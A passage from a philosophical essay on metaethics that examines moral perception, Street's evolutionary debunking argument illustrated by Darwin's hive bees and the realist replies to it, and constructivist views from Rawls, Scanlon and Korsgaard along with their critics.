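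Lewis could reply that "we" refers to people with the dispositions we *actually* have, so cruelty would still be wrong in a world where everybody enjoyed it. He says his theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different, but it comes "too close for comfort". His discomfort seems justified, because people in the world where everybody enjoys cruelty could use "we" in the same way and reach the opposite verdict. McDowell can say that cruelty would not merit their approval, but he then has to rely on the notion of merit that caused the earlier trouble. Smith thinks Lewis is right not to rest his theory on a close analogy between values and secondary qualities.

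Millgram's *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint* adds another difference between values and colours. Paint changes a thing's colour by coming between the thing and the people who look at it. If values were secondary qualities, we should be able to change them in a similar way. Propaganda can change how an atrocity looks to people, but it seems to leave the atrocity's value unchanged, just as shining a red lamp on a white wall leaves the wall white.

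### Showing someone what he cannot see

Suppose Tom is colour-blind and doubts that his red socks differ from his green ones. He can write numbers inside five of each, then repeatedly mix them up and ask a friend to sort them into two piles of five without looking at the numbers. If she puts the same five in the red pile every time, she is detecting something he can't. Someone guessing would pick the same five only once in 252 tries on average. Tom can repeat the test with a stranger, and he can use an instrument to measure the light each sock reflects. He doesn't have to see red himself, or know in advance whose eyesight is good.

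The instrument does not measure redness directly. Boghossian and Velleman argue in *Colour as a Secondary Quality* (1989) that colour experience correlates with surface reflectance but is not an experience *of* it. If the instrument found a difference between two socks that look identical to everyone, nobody would infer that the socks differ in colour and that all humans fail to see it. Instruments confirm that a physical difference underlies what people see, but human sight determines which physical differences count as differences of colour.

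A moral version of Tom's test would be easy to run by asking several people to sort descriptions of acts into right and wrong. They might agree very well, but slaveholders might have agreed just as well about which slaves were "insolent". The slaveholders' agreement would show that they were responding to a real pattern in how the slaves behaved, such as whether they lowered their eyes, but not that this behaviour merited punishment. It is hard to say what would show that, since there are no known correct answers against which to check moral judges.

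Some kinds of moral blindness do have a test that doesn't depend on sharing anyone's moral views. The man who made the joke can find out that it humiliated his colleague if he asks her or notices that she now avoids him. Insensitive people often miss facts like this, which others notice and which usually matter morally, so the comparison with colour-blindness works fairly well for them.

The analogy with perception works much less well for someone who notices everything and is unmoved. Kelly and McGrath's believer in random killing may see his victims' terror clearly. Ruth and Daniel both see that their uncle is frightened, trusts them and longs for good news. If one of them is blind to something, it is how much these facts matter, which no instrument measures. A person who changes her mind may say that she used to be blind, but the readers of Carlsmith's imaginary novel would say the same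 after it had made them selfish, so saying it doesn't show that her new view is correct.

### Do people literally see that an act is wrong?

Robert Audi argues in *Moral Perception* (2013) that people sometimes do perceive that an act is wrong. Someone who finds children burning a cat sees that the act is wrong *by* seeing the features that make it wrong, much as she can see that a man is angry by seeing his face. Wrongness doesn't need to have a distinctive look, as red does, but her experience of the scene may include a felt sense of it. Audi can therefore answer Mackie that moral perception needs no special faculty, because she sees the burning cat through ordinary vision and the wrongness itself doesn't have to cause anything.

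The comparison with anger is imperfect, though. The man's expression is good evidence of his anger because the anger causes it, but the wrongness of burning a cat does not cause the flames.

Pekka Väyrynen offers a simpler explanation in *Doubts about Moral Perception* (2018). He thinks people see only the non-moral features of the scene and pass from these to a moral judgement by habit, so quickly that they don't notice the step. Harman's physicist exclaims "there goes a proton" just as fast, but she sees only a vapour trail. If habit and background beliefs can explain the whole experience, we don't need to suppose that people see wrongness too.

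Preston Werner defended moral perception in *Moral Perception and the Contents of Experience* (2016) by comparing two people who watch the cat burn, one of whom lacks emotional empathy. They receive the same visual information, but their experiences differ, and Werner thinks the best explanation is that only the empathetic one perceives the act as bad. A critic can reply that their experiences differ because only the empathetic one is upset. In later work, Werner and Jonna Vance argue that moral perception may consist partly in how a person's attention responds to what is morally important in a scene.

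Experiments have not settled whether people can perceive wrongness. Ana Gantman and Jay Van Bavel reported in 2014 that people recognised moral words, such as "justice", more often than other words when both flashed briefly on a screen. They took this as a sign that moral content affects what people are aware of seeing. Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl found the same effect in 2015 with words about clothes, including "pajamas". They argued that the moral words were related, so reading one made the next easier to recognise. Even if Gantman and Van Bavel were right, their result would show only that people are quick to notice moral words, not that they can perceive wrongness.

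Perception cannot be the only source of moral beliefs, because people judge the footbridge case without having seen anyone push a man off a bridge. Audi's view would still matter if perception supported some moral beliefs independently of other moral beliefs. Beisbart and Brun's version of reflective equilibrium needs starting judgements with independent credibility, and seeing that an act is wrong might give them that credibility.

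How a scene looks to someone depends partly on what she has learned to notice and care about. A slaveholder might have seen insolence in a raised voice as immediately as a passer-by sees wrongness in the burning of a cat. Before an agent relies on how things look to her, she has to ask whether whatever shaped her perception was likely to make it accurate.

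## Darwin's hive bees: values shaped by natural selection

Charles Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people lived under exactly the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere.

Darwin thought that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once its intellect was about as powerful as ours. It would be miserable when it remembered following a brief impulse, such as hunger, instead of a more lasting social instinct. But its instincts would determine which acts it regretted, so a bee with a conscience might feel guilty about sparing her brother.

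The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would want a milder way to control the population. Darwin replied in a later edition that he doubted this, since some human societies had dealt with the same problem by killing baby girls.

Most realists will want to say that the bee is wrong about her duty. They then have to explain why natural selection misled her and not us, since she is as sincere as we are and her conscience has the same kind of origin as ours.

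### What natural selection influenced

Street turned this problem into a dilemma for realists. Her premise is that natural selection has enormously influenced which evaluative judgements people make, although culture, chance and reflection have too.

Part of her evidence is that some values are fatal. A creature that saw danger as a reason to approach would walk off cliffs, and one that saw kinship as a reason to attack would kill its young. People's most widespread judgements are also the ones that natural selection would lead us to expect. In very different cultures, people think that they have reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. Hardly anyone thinks that a favour is a reason to harm whoever did it, though people could have thought so. Chimpanzees also seem to feel some pull towards helping those who have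 groomed them or shared food with them.

Street calls such a pull a *basic evaluative tendency*, an unreflective experience of something as called for, which requires no language. A bird may have a simple version when it feels moved to feed its chicks. A full evaluative judgement, such as "I ought to return favours", requires language and the ability to question it.

This distinction matters because natural selection can act only on traits that parents pass on genetically. Whether someone believes she ought to return favours probably depends much more on her upbringing than on her genes. But Street thinks that for most of our evolutionary history, genes explained much of the variation in basic tendencies. Selection shaped those tendencies, which influenced the judgements people made. If we had evolved like lions, for example, men might feel that killing another man's children was sometimes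 called for, and our considered morality would probably be different too.

Street admits that the details are speculative. In *Evolutionary hypotheses and moral skepticism*, Isserow calls the evolutionary part of such arguments a "how-possibly" story, a hypothesis about how our moral beliefs might have arisen by natural processes. The story is convincing for love of one's children, but less so for Ruth's view that honesty matters more than kindness at a deathbed, which probably owes more to how her parents raised her.

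### If selection had nothing to do with the truth

A realist who accepts Street's premise has to say whether the influence of selection is related to the independent truths about value. Suppose she says it is not. Street compares our ancestors to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. He might arrive, but only by luck. Similarly, if selection heavily influenced our evaluative judgements and had no connection with their truth, most of them are probably mistaken.

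Street adds that a lucky match is very unlikely because there are so many possible evaluative judgements. Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, points out that this part of the argument does not depend on evolution. There are also countless coherent sets of beliefs about the physical world, so the same reasoning would cast doubt on everything we believe.

Vavova thinks a *debunker*, someone who uses the origin of our moral beliefs to undermine them, should argue more like an optometrist than like a traditional sceptic. A sceptic says that your eyes might be deceiving you, while an optometrist shows you test results that make it likely that they are. The debunker likewise has to give evidence that natural selection is a bad guide to value.

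### If selection favoured knowing the truth

The realist may say instead that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognise what they had reason to do. Parfit suggested to Street that natural selection may have favoured people for their ability to respond to reasons, as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. Street calls this the *tracking account*. If it is true, selection made our judgements more accurate.

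But it is a scientific hypothesis, and Street thinks there is a better one. According to her *adaptive link account*, evaluative judgements helped our ancestors because they connected circumstances with useful behaviour. A reflex connects touching a hot surface with pulling one's hand away, and a Venus flytrap connects an insect's arrival with snapping shut. Similarly, the judgement that one should return a favour connects receiving help with giving it. People who made this judgement tended to keep their allies and leave more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true.

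Street compares the two accounts in three respects.

- *Simplicity.* Both accounts say that certain judgements helped people to reproduce. The tracking account adds independent evaluative truths and an ability to detect them.
- *Clarity.* It is easy to see why animals benefit from noticing a predator, which might eat them. It is much harder to see why they would benefit from detecting non-natural truths, which cannot affect them at all. Most animals cannot detect very low-frequency electromagnetic waves, and an organ for doing so would cost energy and gain them nothing.
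- *Explanatory power.* People tend to favour members of their own group over outsiders. The adaptive link account explains this easily, because help given within the group went mostly to relatives and to people who might return it. The tracking account cannot explain it by saying that outsiders really matter less, since many of us now think they don't.

The adaptive link account also explains why nobody thinks an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it, since such a judgement would have been useless to our ancestors. The tracking account adds only that the judgement is false.

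I think this comparison badly damages the tracking account of truths that cause nothing. A realist might reply that our grasp of value is a by-product of some other ability. Natural selection did not favour our ancestors for doing astrophysics, but people can do it because they inherited more general abilities. Street answers that a capacity to grasp independent evaluative truths would have to be highly specialised, and that it is no more likely than the human eye to have arisen purely by accident.

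That answer may be hasty, because moral knowledge might require only ordinary reasoning. But reasoning needs premises, and a moral reasoner has to start with some of the judgements that Street has called into question. Astronomers, by contrast, can check their premises against what they see through a telescope.

### Starting from the value of survival

Street holds that a realist who accepts any relation between selection and value must accept the tracking account. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, proposes a different relation, which he calls pre-established harmony. Two clocks can agree because someone set them to the same time, even though neither affects the other. Enoch thinks our evaluative beliefs may agree with the evaluative truths in a similar way.

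His explanation begins with the assumption that survival is at least somewhat good. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010) reconstructs the rest roughly as follows.

1. Natural selection favoured creatures that valued what helped them to survive and reproduce.
2. If survival is somewhat good, what helps creatures to survive is usually somewhat good too.
3. So natural selection favoured creatures that valued things which are usually somewhat good.

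An ancestor who wanted food, feared leopards and looked after her baby left descendants because these attitudes kept her and her baby alive, not because she perceived any evaluative truth. But if survival is good, she was right to value food, safety and her baby's welfare.

Philosophers call this a *third-factor* reply, because something other than the beliefs or the truths explains why the two agree. Here the third factor is survival, since selection for survival explains the beliefs and the value of survival makes many of them true. Enoch needs to explain only a modest correlation between beliefs and truths, because he does not think our evaluative beliefs are especially accurate. Once people have some true beliefs, they can try to correct the rest by reasoning.

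An intelligent bee could use the same argument. Darwin thought that bees had acquired their instincts for the good of the community, so killing her brothers presumably helps the hive survive. If survival is good, she is right that there is some reason to kill them. A realist can add that her brothers' survival is also good and she gives it too little weight.

This reply lets the realist still say that the bee is wrong, but it shows a limit of Enoch's argument. Even if natural selection leads creatures to value real goods, it may lead them to rank those goods badly. Ruth and Daniel need a reason to trust their rankings, and the value of survival doesn't provide one.

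### Starting from pleasure and pain

In *Darwin and Moral Realism*, Skarsaune begins with pleasure instead. Natural selection led our ancestors to enjoy nourishing food, sex, their children's welfare and the respect of their group, because those who enjoyed these things pursued them more vigorously and left more descendants. People tend to judge that what they enjoy is good. If pleasure is usually good for the person who feels it, many of these judgements are true. Pain works the same way, since injuries hurt and people judge them bad.

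On this account, selection made food pleasant, which both made eating good for people and led them to believe that it was good. Selection did not give them the ability to detect values that already existed. If our ancestors had come to enjoy different things, those things would have been good for them.

Skarsaune argues that the realist is safe from Street's dilemma whether or not pleasure is good, and he does not claim to know that it is. If pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad, selection has pushed many of our judgements towards the truth. If not, a great many of them are false whatever the correct theory of value is. We would be wrong to think that we have a reason to take an aspirin for a headache, or that army cooks have a reason to make the food tasty. The realist would then have to accept that people are badly mistaken, but this would be true.

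This cleverly avoids begging the question, but it tells an agent only that her judgements are in reasonable shape if one of her most basic judgements is right. It also covers only some of her judgements. Skarsaune replies that selection has much less influence where pleasure and pain are not involved. For example, Christian ethics rejects returning harm for harm, and Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism. But if people can reject these tendencies so easily, they need another way to find out whether they should.

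Street had anticipated the appeal to pain. If pain is a sensation that a creature might enjoy, she doubts that it would be bad for a creature that did. Some patients report that after taking certain drugs they still have the same sensation but no longer mind it. If a sensation instead counts as pain only when the creature unreflectively takes it to be bad, then its badness depends on an evaluative attitude, and realism about that badness fails.

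Skarsaune answers that Street conflates several states, including disliking a sensation, wanting it to stop and judging it to be bad. A dog can dislike being burnt without having the concept of badness. He says that realists such as Parfit and Thomas Nagel meant that someone who is in pain and judges that it isn't bad for him is usually mistaken, not that pain would be bad even if nobody minded it.

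Skarsaune seems right to me about this. Street herself allows realists to say that Hitler's depravity depended on what Hitler valued. They can likewise say that pain is bad partly because the sufferer dislikes it, as long as the truth that such sensations are bad does not depend on anyone's attitude *towards that truth*.

### Which assumptions are fair?

Enoch assumes that survival is good. But natural selection would have led people to believe this whether or not it was true, so a debunker will say that he is assuming one of the beliefs being challenged. Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, compares Enoch to a patient who has just learned that he may be colour-blind. The patient points to a chair and says, "But that is blue, and it looks blue to me," relying on the same eyesight he has been given reason to doubt.

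Vavova replies with a dilemma for the debunker, who must either allow evaluative assumptions or forbid them. If the debunker allows them, we may assume that survival is good and pain is bad, and use these judgements to correct our other evaluative judgements. Vavova argues that a debunker who forbids them cannot show that we are likely to be mistaken.

The debunker's argument itself needs an evaluative premise. Natural selection favours useful beliefs over true ones, but that alone does not make a belief suspect. Selection also favoured useful beliefs about cliffs and tigers, and those were mostly true, because people with false ones tended to die. The debunker therefore has to add that true moral beliefs often differ from useful ones. Most of us agree, since we don't think people have a duty to produce as many babies as possible. But that is a moral judgement, so someone who had set aside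 every moral judgement could not use it.

Vavova's argument shows that a debunker cannot discredit all our moral beliefs while relying on some of them. I am less sure that the debunker needs to rely on any in particular. Suppose a man learns that he formed all his beliefs about a remote village by rolling dice. He should give them up even if he knows nothing else about the village. Vavova could answer that he does know that dice don't determine what villages are like. The debunker could reply that she is assuming something equally general, that value isn't simply whatever helps creatures reproduce. That is much less clearly a moral assumption than "survival is good" is.

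Vavova claims only that the evolutionary argument gives us no good reason to abandon all our moral beliefs, and does not claim to have shown that they are reliable. This is a real defence, but the intelligent bee could use it too. If we and the bee may each rely on our own moral judgements, each may conclude that natural selection misled the other, and somebody who trusted neither would still have no way to choose between us.

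Vavova also points out that her version of the debunker's argument has no premise about realism, so anyone who thinks that morality requires more than producing descendants has to answer it. Street avoids the problem by being a constructivist. On her view, evaluative truths follow from our attitudes, so we need no further explanation of why these truths match attitudes that natural selection influenced.

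### How far naturalist realism escapes

Naturalist realists can answer Street's objection that grasping evaluative truths would have been useless. If Boyd is right that goodness consists in meeting human needs, noticing it would have helped our ancestors, since people who couldn't tell what harmed their children or angered their neighbours did badly.

Sterelny and Fraser defend such a view by identifying moral facts with facts about cooperation and the conditions that support or undermine it. In their view, true moral beliefs were a "fuel for success" because they helped people navigate social life. This makes the tracking account and the adaptive link account compatible, since a belief about who deserves trust could guide useful behaviour *because* it was true. They add that science vindicates morality only in part, since not all strands of moral thinking track cooperation.

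Street replies that such a naturalist has only moved the problem. The naturalist may be able to explain how people learned what supports cooperation, but must also explain how anyone knows that moral facts *are* facts about cooperation. Naturalists usually say that we work this out by reflective equilibrium. But natural selection influenced the judgements we would start from, and knowing which natural facts goodness consists in would not have helped our ancestors reproduce.

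Some naturalists avoid this difficulty by letting people's attitudes determine which natural facts are good. Street counts Railton's theory of a person's good among these views. Suppose Ann would want to want a long life if she were fully informed. If her attitudes changed enough that this was no longer true, then on Railton's theory a long life would no longer be part of her good. Street therefore calls the theory antirealist and says that it escapes her dilemma.

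Naturalists who remain realists in her sense partly escape this problem, because they can explain more easily than non-naturalists how people came to know a great deal about harm, need and cooperation. But a hive that kills its surplus males may cooperate extremely well, so an agent looking for the correct criterion of value still needs to know whether cooperation is the right thing to measure. Natural selection gives the agent no independent reason to think it is.

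### What reflection can correct

Many people have come to reject the tendency to favour their own group, which might suggest that reflection can overcome the influence of natural selection. Street accepts that reflection has changed what people value, but she argues that it always tests some evaluative judgements against others. If natural selection had corrupted nearly all of these judgements, people would be using corrupted judgements to correct other corrupted judgements.

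How much reflection can achieve therefore depends on how accurate the judgements it starts from are. Suppose someone has three independent judgements about each of many yes-or-no questions and always sides with the majority. If each judgement has a 70% chance of being right, she will be right about 78% of the time. If each has only a 30% chance, she will be right about 22% of the time, so comparing her judgements makes her less accurate. Real judgements are not independent, but the example shows why scientists are in a better position. They could start from their ancestors' beliefs about rocks and predators, which were mostly accurate.

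An agent can still use evolution to question *particular* judgements. If she learns that people favour their own group because doing so once helped their relatives and allies, she may trust that tendency less, but only if she thinks that being a relative or an ally is not what makes a person matter. This limited debunking argument relies on some values to correct others, and neither Street's argument nor Vavova's gives her a reason to avoid it. It would have been useful to Sidgwick's superior bee, provided she already cared a little about her brothers.

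Philosophers still defend and attack the wider argument. *Can rational reflection save moral knowledge from debunking* (2023) defends the conclusion that all our moral beliefs lack justification, because it would take an unlikely coincidence for evolution to have made us reliable about moral truths. Koon's *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* (2024) counts such arguments as a prominent challenge to realism.

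Williamson's 2025 reply to Street would allow intelligent bees to have true beliefs about a property of their own. But Clarke-Doane's 2026 objection applies here too. If we had evolved to track the bees' property, we might have known a great deal about it and still acted wrongly. An agent who worries that natural selection distorted her values would have to ask whether it had led her to care about the wrong things, even if all her beliefs were true.

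Evolution is only one of the influences she has to consider. Street says any good causal explanation of our values would raise the same dilemma if it was extensive enough and did not mention independent evaluative truths. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, concludes that debunkers should draw on history as well as biology. This would make the argument more relevant to Ruth and Daniel, who inherited much the same tendencies but grew up to rank honesty and kindness differently.

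## Cake, trials and gambling: discovery and construction compared

If constructivists such as Street are right, someone looking for the correct criteria of value is not trying to discover a fact that already exists. Rawls described three kinds of procedure in *A Theory of Justice* that help to explain what she is doing instead.

Suppose two children want to share a cake equally. If one cuts and the other chooses, the cutter gets whichever piece is left, so she will cut as evenly as she can. The standard for a good result, equal shares, doesn't depend on the method, and the method is sure to meet it if the cutter wants as much cake as she can get and can cut accurately. Rawls called this *perfect procedural justice*.

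A criminal trial also has an independent standard, since the court should convict the defendant only if he committed the crime. But a trial is a case of *imperfect procedural justice*, because no rules of evidence guarantee this result. The court can convict an innocent man even when the lawyers, judge and jury all do their jobs properly.

Gambling has no independent standard for who should end up with the money. If some friends spend an evening placing fair bets and one of them goes home with most of the money, the result is fair because fair bets led to it. It would have been equally fair if someone else had won. Rawls called this *pure procedural justice*.

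Realists treat moral inquiry like the trial, which is a fallible way of finding out something that was settled before it began, namely whether the defendant did it. They think reflective equilibrium, an ideal self or a wise friend may lead Ruth and Daniel to the truth about honesty and kindness but cannot create that truth. Constructivists treat moral inquiry more like the gamble, because they think the correct answer is whatever the correct procedure produces. In 1980 lectures quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, Rawls denied that the people who choose principles in his theory are seeing an existing moral order clearly. He said there are no moral facts apart from the procedure.

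The philosopher Christine Korsgaard calls the two positions "substantive realism" and "procedural realism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) explains that, on both views, moral questions have answers and there are correct procedures for reaching them. The substantive realist thinks the procedures are correct because they track the answers, while the procedural realist thinks the answers are correct because the procedures lead to them.

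### Procedures that assume some values

Rawls's own procedure is an imaginary choice. Free and equal citizens must agree on the terms of their cooperation from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from them who they are and what they care about most. A rich man cannot insist on low taxes for the rich, because he doesn't know he is rich. The principles these citizens would agree to are the correct principles of justice.

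Scanlon proposed a similar account of right and wrong in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). An act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced agreement. Ruth and Daniel could ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle permitting kind lies to the dying. Ruth might say that under such a principle no dying person could trust good news. Daniel might say that a principle forbidding the lies would make some people die in needless misery. To use Scanlon's test, they have to judge which complaint is stronger, which is very close to their original disagreement.

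Both theories are *restricted* forms of constructivism, meaning that each constructs one part of ethics from reasons it takes for granted. Rawls starts from the reasons free and equal citizens have when they look for fair terms. Scanlon starts from people's reasons to reject principles and their reason to live with others on terms those others could not reasonably reject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a realist could accept either theory and treat these underlying reasons as independent facts, as Scanlon seems to. Rawls later deliberately left the matter open so that citizens with different philosophies could share a conception of justice.

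*Thoroughgoing* constructivists try to explain all reasons in this way, so they cannot begin with any values, only with formal requirements such as consistency. Street holds that the truth of a normative claim consists in its "being entailed from within the practical point of view" (quoted in Schwartz and Velasco 2019). This definition is hard to make precise. Schwartz and Velasco argue that even the claim that Ann has reason to buy a calculator does not follow from Ann's own point of view or from that of an agent in general.

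Street follows Hume in expecting agents with different attitudes to end up with different reasons. Korsgaard follows Kant and argues that everyone who reasons properly is committed to the same basic value. If she is right, procedural rationality is enough to lead an agent to particular moral values, and a more rational agent would be better placed to find them.

### From reflection to humanity

When her uncle asks about his son, Ruth feels an urge to change the subject. A dog with an urge to leave the room would simply leave, but Ruth can notice her urge and ask whether it gives her a reason to act. Korsgaard's argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) begins from this ability and goes roughly as follows.

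1. People can step back from their desires and ask whether to act on them. While they are reflecting, they cannot act without taking something to be a reason.
2. A desire gives a person a reason if she would endorse acting on it after reflection.
3. To decide what to endorse she needs a principle. She could question any principle that came from outside her, so it must be one she gives herself.
4. This principle expresses her *practical identity*, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living.
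5. She can give up most of her practical identities, but she must have some, because otherwise she would have no reasons to act.
6. She needs a practical identity because she is human, meaning a reflective animal that acts for reasons. So if she treats any of her identities as a source of reasons, she must value her own humanity.
7. She must also value the humanity of other people.

In step 3 Korsgaard uses Kant's test of whether a person could will her principle as a law, and illustrates it with an example from Plato. A man might keep his own weapon because he wants it, refuse to return a friend's weapon because he wants it, or refuse to return it because the friend has gone mad and may hurt someone. The second is wrong, but it has the same purpose as the first and is the same act as the third. Korsgaard concludes that a principle is good because of how the act and the purpose fit together.

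Korsgaard admits that this test does not determine whom the law must cover. Someone could make it his law to do whatever he wants at each moment, or to serve his own interests over his whole life. This is why she needs practical identities. Ruth may think of herself above all as an honest person and Daniel as a loving nephew, and each might say of the other's proposal, "I couldn't live with myself." Korsgaard thinks people's obligations come from what their identities forbid in this way.

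Step 6 is meant to take them beyond these particular identities. Korsgaard considers a communitarian, who holds that people need close ties to a family, a nation or a tradition. If someone asks why his own ties matter, he will say that human beings cannot live meaningful lives without them. But that reason applies to everyone, and it assumes that human beings in general matter. In defending his loyalty to one group, he therefore finds that he values something he shares with everyone else.

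### The disputed steps

Realists can object as early as step 2, much as Enoch objected to the idea that idealised desires create value. A desire's survival under reflection may be like a jury's verdict, which is good evidence of guilt but doesn't make anyone guilty.

Korsgaard adapts step 6 from Kant, who thought that things are important because they are important to us, and that we must therefore regard ourselves as important. This step is open to a different objection, that a source of value need not itself have value of the same kind. A queen can make people knights without being a knight. Korsgaard's later wording may avoid this difficulty. Korsgaard writes in *Valuing Our Humanity* that in treating what is good for us as good absolutely, "we express the value we necessarily place upon ourselves". On this reading, Ruth was already assuming her own value when she thought her ends worth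 pursuing, so she does not infer it from the value of those ends.

Even so, showing that people must *value* humanity doesn't show that humanity *is* valuable. Barry Stroud raised a similar objection in 1968 to arguments against scepticism that start from what anyone must believe in order to think at all. Such arguments may show that we can't avoid a belief, but the belief could still be false. Korsgaard can reply that for a constructivist there is no further fact that could make the belief false. That reply depends on step 2, so it won't persuade a realist.

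Step 7 is probably the weakest. An egoist could accept that each person's humanity gives that person reasons, but deny that your reasons are reasons for *him*. Korsgaard concedes that consistency alone cannot refute him. She argues instead that reasons are public, as meanings are. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that nobody could have a language that others could not, even in principle, understand. Korsgaard thinks there can't be private reasons either, and that people show this in how they treat one another. If someone calls your name in the street, you may walk on, but you will usually feel that you owe them an explanation. If a stranger you are tormenting asks how you would like it if someone did that to you, you realise that you would think your tormentor was obliged to stop. You would think so simply because you are a person, so you must admit that your victim can make the same demand.

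The comparison with language supports less than Korsgaard needs. Wittgenstein's argument shows at most that other people must be able to understand my reasons. A chess player can understand why her opponent wants to take her queen without having any reason to help. The victim's question is a stronger challenge, but the egoist may answer that he would hate to be tormented and would do anything to stop it, without thinking that his tormentor had any obligation.

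*A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* reads her as holding that we universally value the identity of a potential citizen in a "kingdom of ends", Kant's name for a community of all rational beings, rather than freedom in itself. That makes the last step even more important, because an egoist can value his own freedom without seeing himself as anyone's fellow citizen.

If the whole argument works, it gives Ruth and Daniel a criterion but not yet an answer. Both can say they value their uncle's humanity. Korsgaard thinks there are objective reasons against deceiving people, which favours Ruth. But she also says obligations can conflict, and that her argument is about where they come from, not how to weigh them.

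### Names for solutions

Korsgaard thinks realists misunderstand what moral words are for. Suppose it is a fact that deception is wrong. She asks how knowing this could give Ruth a reason to tell the truth if Ruth did not already care about avoiding what is wrong. She complains that realists simply assert that some facts have authority over us, which is what a moral sceptic doubts.

In *Realism and Constructivism in Twentieth Century Moral Philosophy*, Korsgaard (2008) thinks that a normative concept refers to the solution of a practical problem, whatever that solution turns out to be. She thinks it is a mistake to assume that every concept describes reality. "Justice", for example, names whatever solves the problem of how to distribute the benefits of cooperation, and Rawls's principles are a proposed solution. "Right" names the solution to the problem of what to do, and "good" the solution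 to the problem of what to aim for and care about.

This would explain why moral knowledge matters to the person who has it. Clarke-Doane's visitor to Moral Twin Earth knows which acts have which properties but still has to decide what to do. If "right" names the solution to the problem of what to do, she does not know what is right until she has solved that problem.

However, some things people call solutions don't work. "Cure" is also a word for whatever solves a problem, and whether a drug cures malaria is an ordinary fact that a whole profession could get wrong. A realist can say there are similar facts about which answers solve practical problems. *The practical turn in ethical theory* is one attempt to answer Korsgaard on the realist's behalf. She may not object to every form of realism, since *Metaethics and Its Discontents* quotes her saying that realism and expressivism are both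 true, but in a way that makes them boring.

Korsgaard's account also leaves it unclear what would count as solving Ruth and Daniel's problem. Either answer will do if they only need something to say to their uncle, but if they want to know what they have most reason to say, they need a standard for judging one answer better than another. Korsgaard has to derive that standard from the requirements of agency itself, so her account is no stronger than the argument for those requirements.

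### What is left to discover

In *Ethical constructivism*, Bagnoli (2022) presents construction by correct reasoning as an alternative to both discovery and invention. People can be mistaken about what correct reasoning leads to, so they can be wrong about constructed values, even though such values may sound invented.

Gambling is a misleading comparison for most forms of constructivism. Rawls noted that a fair gamble settles who gets the money only if people actually carry it out, so nobody can collect winnings by proving that she would have won. But most constructivists care about what a procedure would produce, whether or not anyone follows it. A chess problem is a closer comparison. Whether White can force checkmate in six moves depends entirely on the rules and the position of the pieces, both of which people made up. Experts may still take years to find the winning line, and they may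 be astonished when they do.

An agent can make several kinds of mistake on this view. She can reason badly, or reason well from false beliefs about her situation. She can also have the wrong procedure in mind, like someone who tries to solve the chess problem without knowing that pawns can become queens. Korsgaard's communitarian makes another kind of mistake when he overlooks something he was committed to all along.

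On a constructivist view, an agent cannot follow the correct procedure perfectly, with all the relevant information, and still get the wrong answer. This rules out the moral equivalent of an innocent man being convicted after a flawless trial. To a realist, that is the error most worth worrying about. A constructivist will reply that if an error could survive every possible improvement in our reasoning, nobody could ever have grounds for suspecting that she had made it.

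### Moral constraints in the procedure

Whether a result is correct then depends entirely on which procedure is correct. Even gambling needs rules about the procedure, because the result is unfair if someone loaded the dice or forced the others to bet.

In *Moral Realism: A Defence* (2003), Russ Shafer-Landau presents constructivists with a dilemma. If the procedure contains moral constraints, such as treating everyone as an equal, those constraints did not come from the procedure, so some moral truths are not constructed. If it contains none, there is no reason to expect its results to resemble morality. For example, if three children divide a cake by majority vote, two of them can vote to split it between themselves. If we call that vote unfair and demand a procedure that protects the third child, we are using a standard of fairness we had before we chose the procedure.

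The dilemma resembles an old problem with basing morality on God's commands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if we should obey God's commands because he knows what is right, then standards of right exist independently of his will. Without such standards, it is unclear why anyone should obey.

Rawls and Scanlon can accept that their procedures contain values, since they never claimed to construct everything. But then an agent can't use their theories to find out whether those values are correct. Rawls would test the values by reflective equilibrium, which brings back all the doubts about the judgements people start with.

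Thoroughgoing constructivists must defend a procedure without moral constraints. They can fairly ask why its results should match our existing moral opinions, which may be wrong. But a theorist who would accept any result, including the two children's vote, would have little reason to call it morality. Korsgaard answers more ambitiously that moral constraints are already part of being an agent, so nobody needs to put them into the procedure.

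### Why be an agent?

*Constitutivist* theories derive norms from the nature of agency. Korsgaard holds that to act is to make oneself into a unified person, while David Velleman holds that action aims at making sense to the person acting. In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), Enoch grants constitutivists their whole account of agency and argues that their theories still fail. He imagines someone who is happy to be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the aim that all agents must have. The constitutivist needs to give this person a reason to be an agent, and the nature of agency cannot supply one.

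Enoch compares agency with chess. Given the rules and the aim of checkmate, advancing a rook may be the correct move. But if the building is about to collapse, the player should leave. The correct chess move matters to her only if she has a reason to play. Enoch thinks the norms of agency likewise matter only to someone with a reason to be an agent.

Velleman replied in 2009 that the shmagent's question is ambiguous. If whoever asks it is an agent, he already has the aim that agents have. If he isn't, he is not engaged in practical reasoning and so cannot be asking for a reason to do anything.

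*Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (Ferrero 2009) gives a fuller reply. A chess player can step outside the game to consider whether to go on playing, but nobody can step outside agency to consider whether to be an agent, because weighing reasons is what agents do. Even a person considering suicide is still an agent weighing reasons. A creature truly indifferent to reasons might utter the shmagent's words, but, like a parrot repeating them, it would not be raising an objection.

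Enoch suggested that someone who cannot escape agency could still take part half-heartedly, without accepting its aim, as a person might go through the motions of chess. Ferrero answers that going through the motions is pretending, which people do intentionally and for reasons, so nobody can merely pretend to be an agent. He admits that his reply disarms the sceptic without proving him wrong, and that it doesn't guarantee anyone a reason to be an agent.

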